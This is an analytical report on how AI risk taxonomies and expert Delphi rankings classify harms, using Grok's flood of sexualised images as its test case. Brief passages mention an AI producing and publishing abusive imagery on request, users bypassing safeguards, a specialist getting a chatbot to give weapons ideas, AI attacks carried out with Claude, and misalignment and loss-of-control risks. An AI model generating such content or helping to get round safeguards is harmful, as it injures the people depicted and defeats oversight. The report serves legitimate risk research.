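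Newswav reports that three days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. Connolly won, so the fake did not decide the election, but it may still have led some supporters to vote for someone else or stay home.

Raza argues that people, rather than software, identified most of the known fakes. Users and journalists recognised an AI-generated revival of Indonesia's late dictator Suharto, and investigators traced the fake Biden robocalls. Supporters of the older research could argue that detectors prevented the predicted disaster, but Raza found no published record of platforms using them widely enough to have stopped a wave of political fakes. Platforms may not publish everything they block, but anyone who credits the detectors would need some evidence that they worked.

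The fake British announcements were political deepfakes with millions of views, which complicates her claim that the political threat did not arrive. They also give her a better argument against the existing detectors, because the TikTok videos typically combined genuine footage of politicians or newsreaders with AI-generated speech. Software that looked only for a manipulated face could have found nothing wrong.

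## How governments and researchers classify the risks

Raza's complaint that deepfake researchers concentrated on public figures is partly about how they categorized harms. Governments also have to decide which harms matter when they list the risks of generative AI. A risk taxonomy is an ordered list of risk categories with definitions, and the choice of categories affects everyone who later works from it. Testers are probably more likely to test for sexual images if their list has a separate entry for them than if it only mentions "harmful content".

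Developers test a model by turning each risk category into a set of requests and recording how often the model complies. People who report incidents need categories to count similar events together and compare one year with the next. Regulators use categories to tell companies what to assess or prevent.

Testers, people who classify incidents, and regulators need different lists of risk categories. Testers can use hundreds of narrow categories because they write the requests and know what each one is for. Someone classifying an incident from a newspaper article often has too little information to choose between such narrow categories. A regulator, unlike a tester, needs to know whose duty it was to prevent the harm.

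### NIST's twelve risks

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024) lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. It is a "profile", a document that applies the agency's general AI risk framework to one technology. NIST drew on public comments and a working group, and included only risks for which some evidence already existed.

| Risk | What it covers | Suggested group |
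|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents confidently | Model |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime | Model |
| Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorised use of personal information | All three |
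| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing that models need | Ecosystem |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, unequal performance and overly uniform output | Model |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, unreasonable aversion to it, or emotional entanglement with it | Misuse |
| Information integrity | Easier production of false or misleading content | Misuse |
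| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying and exposure of trade secrets | Ecosystem |
| Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content | Harmful imagery, including synthetic CSAM and NCII | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody vetted properly | Model |

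The groups in the last column come from a footnote, where NIST offers them as one possible way to sort the list into model, misuse and ecosystem risks. The twelve entries are listed alphabetically, so their order does not reflect severity.

NIST named each entry after an outcome (such as abusive content), something at risk (such as privacy) or a source of risk (such as the value chain), so one event can belong under several entries. For example, if a company trains a model on photographs from a careless supplier and the model later reproduces a patient's face, the event fits both data privacy and the value chain.

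NIST has no separate category for fraud. It mentions impersonation under information integrity and phishing under information security, so a scam call and a scam email from the same gang could be classified differently. This hardly matters to a company checking its own product for weaknesses, but anyone counting fraud would have to search both categories, which also cover many other problems.

The suggested groups are a rough fit too. Human-AI configuration comes under misuse, yet someone who becomes attached to a chatbot has not used it to harm anyone. NIST puts dangerous recommendations with the model risks and abusive images with misuse, although a user can ask for either and a safeguard could block either. NIST is more careful in its longer descriptions than in its labels. It explains only in the descriptions that restrictions on output can fail when a prompt is new or less explicit,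 and that this applies to abusive content as well as to violence.

### The status of the NIST list in late 2026

AI 600-1 was never binding, because NIST publishes its framework for voluntary use. President Joe Biden required the profile in an executive order that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. That July, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the general framework, according to the notice now at the top of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023).

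The instruction does not name the generative AI profile, but the profile covers the same subjects at length. If NIST applied the instruction to the profile, it would probably have to rewrite or drop the entries on information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts, which make up a quarter of the profile's list of risks. NIST had not done so by June 2026, when its main web page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still presented the profile's 2024 edition.

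On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the general framework, titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the administration is trying to substitute for "artificial intelligence" (gHale, 2026, *AI Risk Management Framework Updated*). The draft keeps the four functions and 72 subcategories, and covers generative AI and agents more fully. NIST will take comments until 8 February 2027. Because the draft succeeds the general framework rather than the profile, the twelve risks remain NIST's list for generative AI for now. A final framework with more on generative AI could make a separate profile less useful.

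### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

Bengio and colleagues classify risks by how the harm comes about. The 2026 edition of their report has three headings and eight risks.

| Heading | How the harm arises | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
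| Malfunctions | A system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Many people and organisations adopt highly capable AI | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

This list is much narrower than NIST's. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, because they chose to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The omission doesn't imply that those problems have become less serious.

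They also warn that the three headings are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Manipulation, for example, comes under malicious use, and most of the discussion concerns people such as propagandists and fraudsters. But it also covers companion apps that foster psychological dependence because developers optimised them to keep users engaged. Those developers may have wanted only a popular product. The heading reflects the usual cause of a risk, which can differ from the cause of a particular event.

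The term "systemic risk" can cause confusion because sources define it differently. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from widespread adoption of AI, even if every system works as intended. The European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, uses "systemic risk" as the EU's AI Act defines it. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess four named systemic risks in their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The International AI Safety Report classifies loss of control as a malfunction and the other three as malicious use, so none of the four is a systemic risk in that report's sense.

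Sexual imagery is not one of the four, but an appendix to the code lists CSAM and NCII among the examples a company should consider when it looks for other systemic risks. A company must therefore always assess whether its model could help someone build a chemical weapon, but has more discretion over whether to treat fake nudes as a systemic risk. The EU's separate ban on nudification systems covers some of this imagery whether or not it counts as a systemic risk.

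### Categories drawn from existing rules

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* starts from existing government and company rules. The researchers, most of them at American universities, collected eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine developers. They wanted documents that restrict particular uses of AI. They left out Microsoft's and Amazon's policies, which they considered too general, and the plans that companies use to decide whether a powerful model is safe to release.

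The researchers read every line of the remaining documents and noted each risk by hand, avoiding language models because they might invent something. They then merged risks that the documents worded differently. OpenAI, for instance, prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, while Google's policy for its open-weight Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession. The researchers put these under shared categories for legal, medical and financial advice, and added separate categories for accounting and government services because only Google's policy mentioned them.

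Finally, they grouped the narrow categories into broader ones, which produced four levels.

| Level | Number of categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | System and operational risks |
| 2 | 16 | Operational misuses |
| 3 | 45 | Advice in heavily regulated industries |
| 4 | 314 | Advice on accounting |

The other three categories at the top level are content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

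Every category comes from a document, so a company can see which rules its own policy lacks. Policies from DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70% of the 45 third-level categories. In 2024, before agents were in common use, only 6 of the 13 sets of company policies explicitly addressed the unsafe operation of autonomous systems.

Wider coverage is not always better. Some of DeepSeek's categories, such as "subverting state power", reflect Chinese rules that the researchers regard as censorship. A taxonomy built from existing rules includes whatever rule-makers wanted to forbid, for good reasons or bad, and omits harms that nobody had yet thought to prohibit. It also depends on how much detail companies choose to publish. OpenAI's 2024 policy described security risks far more briefly than its 2023 policy, although the threat from hackers had not decreased.

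A prohibition is also different from a safeguard. Two companies with identical rules against fake nudes would get the same marks for coverage, even if one enforced them with a working filter and the other didn't enforce them at all.

### The MIT repository's two systems

By 2024 there were so many lists of AI risks that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out to classify the lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) began with 43 documents from a systematic search, and the team had added 22 more by March 2025. The resulting database contains 1,612 risks.

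Some of the documents sorted risks by cause and others by the type of hazard or harm. A category such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake" did not match any single category such as "misuse" or "noisy training data", so the team built two separate systems. The system for hazards and harms has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of listed risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 15% |
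| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 12% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 4% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 7% |
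| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% |

The percentages reflect what people write about, which can differ greatly from what happens. Malicious actors and misuse account for 16% of the listed risks, whereas the Carnegie Mellon team found malicious use in 40% of its generative AI incidents. The repository also covers all kinds of AI, and many of its source documents discuss future systems. The documents covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covered all of them.

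The other system classifies risks by cause. For each risk, Slattery and colleagues recorded whether a human or an AI system acted, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. They defined an intentional outcome as an expected result of pursuing a goal. They recorded anything unclear as "other". They followed the original documents without interpreting them, and the documents were often vague. "Other" accounts for 20% of the entries on who or what acted, 31% on intent and 25% on timing.

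Three options in each column give 27 (3 × 3 × 3) possible descriptions of a cause, and any of them can go with any of the 24 subdomains. Together, the two systems can separate risks that look the same in a plain list. For example, a chatbot might give a user dangerous advice because someone deliberately tampered with it or because its makers trained it on poor data. Both would come under toxic content, but the causes would differ in intent.

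### The Grok images in each scheme

Grok's flood of sexualised images is a good test of the four taxonomies because it depended on several things going wrong. Users asked for the pictures, xAI had launched the editing feature without an effective block, and Grok's account published the results automatically. None of the taxonomies classifies the episode. Three were complete before it happened, and the fourth, the international report, covers evidence published before December 2025.

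| Scheme | Best place for the images | What that records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content; also data privacy | The kind of content | Whether xAI had a safeguard |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, under AI-generated content and criminal activity | The users' intent | xAI's decisions |
| AIR 2024 | Non-consensual nudity; child sexual abuse | The forbidden use, with adults and children separate | Whether anything enforced the rule |
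| Slattery and colleagues | Several subdomains, each with its own cause | Who acted, with what intent and when | How the causes combined |
| EU code of practice | None of the four named risks | Nothing, unless a company adds sexual imagery itself | The whole episode, by default |

NIST's category is the most neutral about blame. It refers to "eased production of and access to" abusive imagery, which describes what Grok did regardless of who was responsible. The reference to access also leaves some room for X's part in publishing the pictures, which the other schemes mostly do not. NIST links each risk to the qualities a trustworthy system should have. For abusive imagery it lists safety, privacy and fairness, but not "secure and resilient", which is probably the closest to withstanding deliberate abuse. NIST does list that quality for dangerous and violent content.

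The pictures fall under malicious use in the international report, where Bengio and colleagues discuss both NCII and CSAM. They note that users can sometimes bypass safeguards or find tools that have none, but they analyse safeguards in a separate chapter on managing risk. It would be hard to also classify the episode as a malfunction, because Grok did what users asked, and calling that a failure requires some idea of what xAI meant it to refuse. The report's examples of unreliability, such as made-up facts and flawed code, are of a different kind.

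AIR 2024 is the most exact about content. It separates non-consensual nudity from other sexual material, and both from the sexual abuse of children. Applying these categories requires facts that may not be available. The CCDH did not establish consent, so its estimate of 3 million images does not show how many belong under non-consensual nudity. The categories also describe what users must not do. Many usage policies forbid users to bypass a product's filters, but that rule does not cover a company's failure to build a filter. AIR 2024 examined the policies of nine developers, not including xAI.

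The MIT categories give the fullest account, provided that the coder divides the episode into parts.

| Part of the episode | Who acted | Intent | Timing | Closest subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users asked Grok to undress people | Human | Intentional | After deployment | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| xAI launched the feature without an effective block | Human | Other | Before deployment | Competitive dynamics, or lack of robustness |
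| Grok posted the pictures publicly | AI | Other | After deployment | Exposure to toxic content |

The subdomain in the top row includes sexual images despite its name, since Slattery and colleagues give "humiliating or sexual imagery" as an example. The middle row is harder to code. A lack of robustness means that a system performs unreliably, which fits the leotard images Grok kept producing after X's second restriction better than it fits early January, when there were few safeguards to fail. Competitive dynamics covers companies that release unsafe systems in a race with rivals. That would fit Vergnolle's account of xAI, but a coder would have to accept her view of the company's motives.

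Intent is just as difficult to classify. Under the definition, the outcome would be intentional if xAI's managers expected people to make sexual pictures of strangers and launched anyway to attract users, and unintentional if they never considered it. Since the evidence of motive is weak, "other" is the safest code.

The categories also group the user with the company, since both are human. Timing only partly separates them here, because xAI left the feature running for about two weeks while the pictures spread, and people made that decision after deployment, just as users made their requests. A column separating users from developers would be more informative than one separating humans from machines.

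### How one category hides two causes

None of these schemes has a single entry for a harm that depended on both a malicious user and a safeguard gap. Neither NIST nor Bengio and colleagues have a category for a missing safeguard. NIST describes some of its risks as cross-cutting, and Bengio and colleagues let their headings overlap, so a coder could file the Grok pictures twice, but not under the safeguard gap. The MIT system comes closest, with one row for the users and another for the company, but it cannot show that the two rows describe the same pictures, or that the harm would have been much smaller if either cause had been absent.

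Coding the whole episode as a single row would be less informative. Because the people and the AI system both acted, the natural code for who acted would be "other", which Slattery and colleagues use when the cause is something else or ambiguous. An episode with a well-understood combination of causes would then get the same code as a document that never mentioned a cause.

A list of risks can reasonably leave out safeguards, because companies use it to consider what could go wrong before they decide on protections, which differ between products. Abusive imagery is a risk for every image generator, but whether a filter is missing depends on the product. Using the same list afterwards to explain what happened is a problem, because it leaves out the role of safeguards.

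Suppose that coders review 100 incidents, with invented figures. A malicious user contributed to 90 of them and a safeguard gap to 70, including 65 in which both were present. Five incidents had neither. If the coders must choose one cause and always choose the user when both apply, the number of safeguard gaps they record is

|G| − |M ∩ G|

where G is the set of incidents with a gap, M is the set with a malicious user, and the vertical bars count the incidents in a set. That comes to 70 − 65 = 5. The published table would show 90 cases of malicious use and five safeguard gaps, and a reader might conclude that better safeguards would achieve very little. In fact, closing every gap could have prevented up to 70 of the harms.

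With the opposite rule, the same incidents would yield 70 safeguard gaps and only 25 malicious users. The first table would help a police force justify its budget, while a campaigner for stricter regulation would prefer the second. Both tables would accurately record the coders' choices, but neither would show that either kind of prevention might have worked in 65 of the incidents.

The study of children's incidents hides joint causes by recording only one failure per incident. The Carnegie Mellon team's preference for the most proximate cause also hides them, though to a lesser degree, because it favors the user, who acts last.

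### The case for simple lists

Allowing several causes makes coding less consistent. If two coders agree on a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, and their disagreements on different questions are independent, they will agree on all of k questions with probability

0.9^k

This is 73% for three questions and 59% for five. A record with five columns may describe each incident better but make it harder to compare one year with the next, because some of the apparent change will come from disagreement between coders. The coders of the children's incidents reached a lower level of agreement than researchers usually want, even with a single primary failure per incident.

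Short lists also suit thin evidence, which is all that most press reports provide. If coders must always say whether a product had a safeguard, some will guess, and their guesses will look the same as facts in the data. A journalist, a police officer and a company lawyer can all apply a broad category such as fraud to the same report with similar results.

A taxonomy with levels can recover some of the detail. Two coders who disagree over which of AIR 2024's 314 categories fits a picture may still agree that it is a content safety risk, and analysts can use whichever level coders agree on reliably enough. This helps with disagreements about content but does not help classify harms with joint causes, because each lower level only divides the same kind of category more finely.

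The better compromise is to keep one main category for the harm and add a few separate fields for its causes, each allowing "unknown" as an answer. The main category would stay as consistent as before, and analysts could ignore any field that coders filled in unreliably. For Grok, the main category would be sexual imagery, and the other fields would record that users asked for it deliberately, that the product had no effective block at first, and that the platform published the results automatically. For most voice-clone scams, the safeguards field would be "unknown". Readers could then see how many cases are unknown, whereas a table with one cause per incident makes it look as if safeguards played no part in them.

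Only the companies hold the records needed to resolve many of those unknowns. Four hundred people from government, industry and universities discussed related problems at a meeting in May 2026. NIST's bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists evidence collection, information sharing, and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

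## Which risks experts rank as most pressing

None of these taxonomies ranks its entries by importance, so they don't help a regulator or company decide what to deal with first. In June 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland published a ranking of the 24 risks in the MIT repository, based on the judgements of 272 experts. The experts ranked dangers such as AI-assisted weapons and extreme concentrations of power highest. Fraud and sexual imagery, which account for many recorded incidents, ranked lower.

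### How the experts rated 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In this method, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds, which lets them correct misunderstandings and change their minds without deferring to whoever is most senior. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

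The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so 163 people rated lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by late 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Someone who expected moderate damage but feared a disaster could therefore express both beliefs. The severity score is the average level:

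S = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

where p₁ to p₅ are the shares of points that the experts gave to each level.

The scale describes each level for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and damage to democracy. Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy.

The experts gave one set of answers assuming business as usual, with no extra measures against AI risks, and another assuming that governments and organisations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

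### The highest-ranked risks

The table shows the five risks with the highest severity scores under business as usual. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe if governments and organisations make the extra efforts.

| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
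| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

The order within the top five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap. These intervals measure how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how wrong those experts might be as a group.

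Only the weapons and cyberattacks category is misuse by definition. The dangerous capabilities category covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accidents, or an AI system pursuing its own goals. The false information category covers errors that a system spreads inadvertently, while deliberate disinformation has its own category.

In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, calls competitive dynamics, or racing against rivals, "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Racing is therefore more a cause of gaps in safeguards than a separate harm, since a company in a hurry is more likely to launch an image editor without an effective block on misuse.

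Mitigation lowered the scores of all 24 risks, but five still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Saeri and colleagues link the persistence of these risks partly to the structure of the industry, such as the advantages large companies get from owning more computing power, which better refusals and filters would not change.

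### Where fraud, toxic content and weak security fall

Much of what incident databases record falls into two of the 24 categories. One covers fraud, scams, targeted manipulation and sexual imagery. The other, toxic content, includes CSAM and hate speech. A third category, AI security vulnerabilities, covers attacks on AI systems, such as the theft from the trading bot linked to Grok.

None of the three ranked in the top five for severity. The experts estimated that, with mitigation, each had a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

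The experts' comments help explain why some risks ranked lower. One thought toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years, because that would also require something like a widespread collapse of institutions. Another expected frequent serious security incidents but thought a catastrophe was unlikely. A third described how fraud could cause serious physical harm if someone used AI to deceive a person with access to hospital systems or the electrical grid. In each case, the usual harm is much less severe than the worst case, which would require something else to go wrong.

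The severity scale also fits sexual abuse poorly. Psychological harm is not among its ten kinds of harm, and none of its examples mentions sexual images. The closest example to the Grok episode is probably "targeted harassment" affecting thousands of people, which is at level 3. The experts rated sexual imagery together with scams, blackmail and plagiarism, so it has no score of its own.

Fraud is easier to place on the scale. Level 4 covers losses from $100 million to $10 billion, which includes the $893 million in losses that the FBI labelled AI-related in 2025. One expert wrote that AI-enabled financial scams cost more than $20 billion a year, a rate at which total losses would pass the catastrophic threshold of $100 billion within five years. The $20 billion estimate looks high, because losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025, with or without AI, came to about $21 billion,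 although worldwide and unreported losses would add a great deal to that total.

In a separate question, all the experts could choose any three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities were each chosen by 21.6%. The experts agreed much less about priorities than a single ranked list suggests, since even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as the roughly 12.5% expected if they had chosen at random.

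### How much weight the scores can bear

The categories overlap. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, a biological weapon made with AI's help would fit both weapons and dangerous capabilities. A race between companies might also have led to the AI model's release. Imagining this one disaster could therefore have led experts to give higher scores to three of the top five risks.

For the same reason, readers shouldn't combine the chances. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

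1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of reading because they asked about each risk separately, and catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

The thresholds treat very different harms as equal. Level 5 includes a $100 billion loss, a million deaths and human extinction. A disaster that killed 900,000 people would count as severe (level 4), one level below the $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues accept that the examples may not be equivalent and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. The financial thresholds also leave a gap, since a $50 billion loss is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5.

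The severity score has a less obvious weakness, which works against rare disasters. Each financial level is roughly a hundred times the one below, but the score treats the levels as equal steps. A risk that was certain to cost $1 billion would score 4. A risk with a 20% chance of costing $100 billion, and otherwise nothing, would score only

5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.8

although its expected loss would be $20 billion, or 20 times as much. This helps to explain why false information made the top five while AI misalignment, meaning systems that act against human goals, did not. The experts gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe, at about 17%, but must have expected less harm from it at the other levels.

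These percentages are averages of the panelists' estimates, not observed rates. The panelists were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accuracy, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher chances than proven forecasters did. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these are for much larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people, so they don't show how far off the panel's figures might be.

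It is also unclear what some experts were estimating. One asked whether the study meant the total harm involving AI or the difference from a world without AI. For a risk such as cyberattacks, which already cause huge losses, estimating total harm could produce a far higher figure. A ranking of total harm would show which problems are large, but not how much safeguards on AI could reduce them.

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT FutureTech's summary of the study, points out that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The paper supports a similar claim partly with American guidance on dam safety. Engineers can use inspections and past failures to estimate the chance that a dam will fail, but nobody has a comparable record for AI-made weapons. The panel's figures are a good reason to investigate the largest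 risks and prepare for them, but are too uncertain to serve as a regulatory threshold.

### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups, from developers to the public, were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. They judged AI users and people affected by AI to be highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and companies that provide computing power and data to have low vulnerability to most of them. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governance actors, meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies.

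This separation between exposure and responsibility is normal in other industries. Passengers are most exposed to a plane crash, but manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing it. Saeri and colleagues argue that AI lacks the mandatory standards, enforcement and liability that make this arrangement work elsewhere. A developer that works on safety gives up time, while everyone else gets much of the benefit. The Carnegie Mellon team reached a similar conclusion from studying incidents.

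The experts disagreed sharply about who was responsible for particular risks. One compared a general-purpose model to a knife and argued that users should bear more responsibility than developers for discriminatory output, because developers could not make the product harmless without making it useless. Another said that developers of specialised systems have the most control over toxic content, since they choose the training data and filters. One expert assigned governance actors little responsibility for fraud, reasoning that a judge is not responsible for the crimes that come to court. Others thought governments had more responsibility than companies because only governments can compel companies to act.

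Some of this disagreement comes from the question itself, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability to act and causal influence, and did not ask about each separately. A fraudster has great causal influence and an obvious obligation to stop, but nobody can rely on him to reduce the risk. A government may be able to prevent much of the harm even if it caused none of it.

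The list of groups also fits misuse badly, because "AI user" covers both the man who makes a fake nude and the customer who trusts a chatbot's bad advice. The experts gave users at most moderate responsibility, but that rating doesn't show how they would judge deliberate abusers. The list also has no obvious place for a social platform that spreads pictures made elsewhere. The ratings are useful evidence that experts expect developers and governments to act first, but they don't show how to divide the blame for an episode like Grok's among the users, xAI for its product and X for publishing the pictures.

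The experts considered the information, finance and national security sectors the most exposed, with finance especially vulnerable to fraud and weak AI security. Banks therefore have a direct interest in preventing misuse of generative AI products, while most developers of those products do not.

### What people who deal with abuse fear

Kelley and colleagues consulted 43 specialists in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online services. They held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025, one each on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Participants came from 15 countries and included people from companies, charities and universities.

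The workshops did not produce a ranking. Participants described memorable experiences with generative AI, changes they expected within a year or two, and ways AI might help them. Most of the researchers worked for Google and held the workshops in its offices, which might have discouraged criticism of technology companies. Some participants were still very critical and repeatedly complained that platforms had not invested enough in safety.

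Participants most feared the volume of harm. A child safety specialist said workloads sometimes rose by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stayed flat. Participants also expected more people to try fraud or harassment, because both now took little skill, and more people to become targets. One said a platform would probably respond faster to a fake of Taylor Swift than to a fake of somebody unknown.

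Many of the examples involved material that broke no rules. Extremists used AI to make funny or attractive pictures that led viewers to more extreme groups. They also hid fragments of propaganda in landscape images, where followers would recognise them but moderation software would not. It was hard to tell a committed extremist from someone who had merely shared an entertaining picture.

The fields differ greatly in how much harm one item can do, which affects how much an increase in volume matters.

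| Field | Harm from a single item | Effect practitioners expected from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Can victimise a child again, even years after the abuse | More new images than existing defences can handle |
| Election integrity | Usually small, but false claims accumulate | A modest change, because the field is already overwhelmed |
| Hate and harassment | From a passing insult to a ruined reputation | More attackers and more targets, with defences already failing |
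| Scams | None if the recipient ignores it, but possibly a person's savings | More scammers and more convincing scams |
| Violent extremism | Often little by itself, but it may draw someone towards violence | Help at every stage, from propaganda to planning attacks |

Counts of harmful items can't rank child abuse imagery, election misinformation and scams against one another, because harm may grow with volume at a different rate in each. Doubling the number of abuse images of real children could nearly double the harm. Doubling the number of false election stories might add much less, because people's attention is limited. A scammer who sends twice as many messages may find twice as many victims, or may reach people who have already learned to ignore them. A platform that judges all its teams by the number of posts removed may therefore neglect the cases where each post does the most harm.

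### How practitioners expect AI to help defenders

Participants in all five fields expected AI to help defenders as well as attackers, though they thought attackers would benefit first. They most often hoped that software would sort the enormous flow of reports, remove the obvious cases and leave people to judge the difficult ones. This could also reduce the amount of traumatic material moderators see.

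Other uses depended on the field. Scam investigators wanted help tracing payments and communications across companies. Hate and harassment specialists hoped for moderation in languages their platforms lacked the staff to cover. One imagined a chatbot that would read abusive messages for victims and guide them through each platform's reporting process. Extremism specialists wanted to write and test messages that might persuade people to turn away from violence. Election specialists were less hopeful about automation, because judging political claims often requires local knowledge, and had more confidence in records of where a picture or video came from.

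Using software to remove posts could also create problems. One participant feared that executives would see it removing the worst posts, conclude that the coded abuse left for people to review was harmless, and dismiss the moderators. Another said that easy cases helped to train new moderators and keep a team's standards consistent.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Kelley and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses every request involving children, which blocks child safety specialists as well as offenders. This may push the specialists towards less secure open-weight models. The researchers suggest giving vetted organisations special access to closed models. This would help larger organisations, but a small charity might struggle to pass the checks, and any account with fewer restrictions would be valuable to a thief.

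### Why the rankings differ

An incident database ranks harms by how often people report them, so a catastrophe that has never happened counts as zero, however likely it is. The Delphi scores do give weight to unprecedented events. Neither method is wrong, but comparing a common harm with a rare disaster requires considering both likelihood and size.

A rough calculation with money shows how uncertain the comparison is. The Consumer Federation of America's estimate of AI-enabled fraud in the United States, $6.3 billion a year, would come to $31.5 billion over five years if it stayed constant. A catastrophe with probability p and an average cost of L has a larger expected cost if

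p × L > $31.5 billion

At the panel's 21% chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, the average cost would have to exceed $150 billion for this risk to outweigh fraud. That is easy to imagine, since a catastrophe is defined as costing at least $100 billion. If the true chance were ten times lower, the average cost would have to exceed $1.5 trillion. The experts did not estimate how bad a typical catastrophe would be, and the fraud figure is an extrapolation, so we can't tell from the available numbers which risk is larger. The calculation also leaves out deaths, which are the main reason to fear weapons.

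The two groups of experts also had different time periods in mind. Practitioners meet people who need help today, whereas the Delphi panel had to consider what AI might be able to do by 2030. But there were exceptions in both groups. One extremism specialist worried about AI that would make it easy to design weapons for 3D printers, and another reported getting a chatbot to provide ideas for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By contrast, one Delphi expert was most concerned about biased systems, scams and misinformation because they were already doing harm.

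The results also depended on whom the researchers chose. A panel with more police officers and victim support workers might have ranked fraud and sexual abuse higher. The wording of the question mattered as well, since overreliance on AI came 20th of 24 for severity but eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked everyone for their greatest concerns. The experts may have cared about effects, such as loneliness or dependence, that the severity scale did not capture.

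Both studies collected their evidence before the surge of Grok images and before the 2026 cyberattacks in which attackers used Claude for much of the work. The surge might have moved sexual imagery up the rankings, and the attacks might have pushed weapons and cyberattacks even higher.

### The case for putting present harms first

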